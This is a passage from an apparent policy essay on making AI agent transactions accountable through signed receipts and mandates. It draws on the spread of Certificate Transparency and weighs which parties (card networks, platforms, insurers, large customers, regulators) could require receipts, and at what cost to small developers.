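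The bank does gain from receipts when it has acted correctly. Suppose it handles ten million agent payments a year, and customers dispute one in 10,000. If a receipt saved two hours of staff time on each of those 1,000 disputes, the bank would save 2,000 hours a year, roughly one employee's work. These numbers are invented, but the savings grow with the number of disputes, so receipts may appeal first to services that have many, such as online shops.

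Mandates are more likely to be adopted than receipts because the merchant that has to check a mandate also benefits from checking it. The merchant gets evidence to use if the customer later denies the purchase.

### How Certificate Transparency spread

The logs for website certificates had a similar problem at first. Certification authorities had to submit certificates and change their software, while most of the benefit went to domain owners and site visitors. Laurie and colleagues published the first specification in 2013, but adoption became widespread only because browser makers required it.

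Google's Chrome first required logging in 2015, but only for a small group of certificates called "extended validation" certificates, which involve stricter identity checks. That September, the logs showed that an authority belonging to Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without Google's permission. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. Chrome extended the rule to all authorities for certificates issued after April 2018, and Apple followed that October. Many visitors to a website whose certificate lacked proof of logging now saw a full-page warning, so authorities could not keep selling such certificates.

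This worked for several reasons. The browser sits between the visitor and the website and can check for the proof on every connection. A few dozen authorities issued nearly all certificates, so only they had to change much. The authority can put the proof inside the certificate, so most website owners had nothing to do. Browser makers also had a direct interest in catching bad certificates, which endangered their users.

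The closest equivalent for agents would be for OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to make their agent software refuse services that don't issue receipts. But a receipt from the bank mainly protects the principal against the agent's operator, and these companies often are the operator. Google had no such conflict when it made certificate authorities log their certificates. An agent that refused to pay through most of the world's banks would also lose users to a less strict competitor, whereas Chrome could start with a small class of certificates without disrupting the rest.

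Agent developers could start with something milder, such as asking for a receipt and telling the user when none arrives. This takes little effort and would at least give services a common format to aim for.

### Who could impose a condition

In October 2015, the main card networks in the US changed who pays for fraud with counterfeit cards. No law required shops to install terminals for chip cards, but if a shop had none, the loss moved from the card's issuer to the shop's side. A network could similarly move the loss from an agent's purchase to whichever party handled it without a valid mandate and receipt. Mastercard already has a format for this evidence, called Verifiable Intent.

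The method has limits. Petrol stations found the new terminals so expensive to install that the card networks extended their deadline to April 2021. The networks also have no power over emails, file edits or most bank transfers, including the payment to the attacker.

Large platforms can move faster. According to *Agent Identification Is a Stopgap. Agent Experience Is the Work*, a blog post from the analytics company Fullstory, Meta and the software company Sierra released a protocol called Poppy on 13 November 2026, and Shopify has already enabled it for all its merchants. With Poppy, an arriving agent declares its identity and finds out what the site allows. A company that can switch on identification for all its merchants within weeks could presumably do the same for receipts.

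Other platforms have blocked agents. United Airlines announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised agents, citing unintended purchases and exposed personal information, and Amazon has blocked agents from Meta's Muse. Platforms may also have commercial motives. Flanagan observes that an agent that compares prices and buys without seeing an advertisement threatens some business models. A platform could therefore use a seemingly neutral condition, such as "only agents that issue signed receipts", to exclude a rival, especially if the platform wrote the specification.

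Insurers benefit from good evidence and usually don't compete with the agents they insure. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many began to require multi-factor login for cyber insurance. They could likewise ask for receipts, or charge less when an outside party keeps a copy. To price that discount, they would need data on how often agents cause losses and how much receipts reduce those losses. The field is probably too young to have much of either.

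Big customers can write the condition into their contracts. The firm in the invoice case is too small to make a bank change its software, but a government or a large retailer might be able to. Such conditions can also disappear quickly. In 2022, the US government told its agencies to collect signed statements about secure development from their software suppliers. It withdrew the requirement in January 2026 and let each agency decide.

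Regulators are the only candidates who can force a service to issue receipts against its own interests. Rinearson welcomed the industry's protocols but expects trust to require regulation in the long run. A narrow rule would be easiest to justify. For example, a financial regulator could require banks to give business customers a signed receipt for each payment that arrives through an API. Banks already record the necessary facts and handle every payment, and there are few enough banks to supervise. A similar duty for every website an agent might visit would cost far more and be much harder to enforce.

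### The cost to small developers

Any such condition has fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. Suppose that audits, key management and registration cost an operator 50,000 euros a year, a made-up figure:

| Actions per year | Cost per action |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 cents |
| 100,000 | 50 cents |
| 10,000 | 5 euros |

A large operator would hardly notice half a cent, but a start-up whose agent books 10,000 trips a year might have to close, even if its agent was safer.

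Certificate Transparency largely avoided this problem. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, has issued free certificates automatically since 2015, so the owner of a tiny website could meet Chrome's condition without asking anyone's permission. Agent credentials could work the same way if free issuers checked only what software can check, such as control of a domain and a key, and if anyone could use a public test to check the format of their receipts.

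Attackers could obtain such credentials as easily as honest developers, just as fraudulent shops get certificates from Let's Encrypt today. A service would therefore still need its own limits for newcomers. A bank might let an unknown operator's agents pay only into accounts already on file, up to a low daily total, and raise the limit after a few months without disputes. A small developer could then build a record with the bank without first getting onto anyone's approved list.
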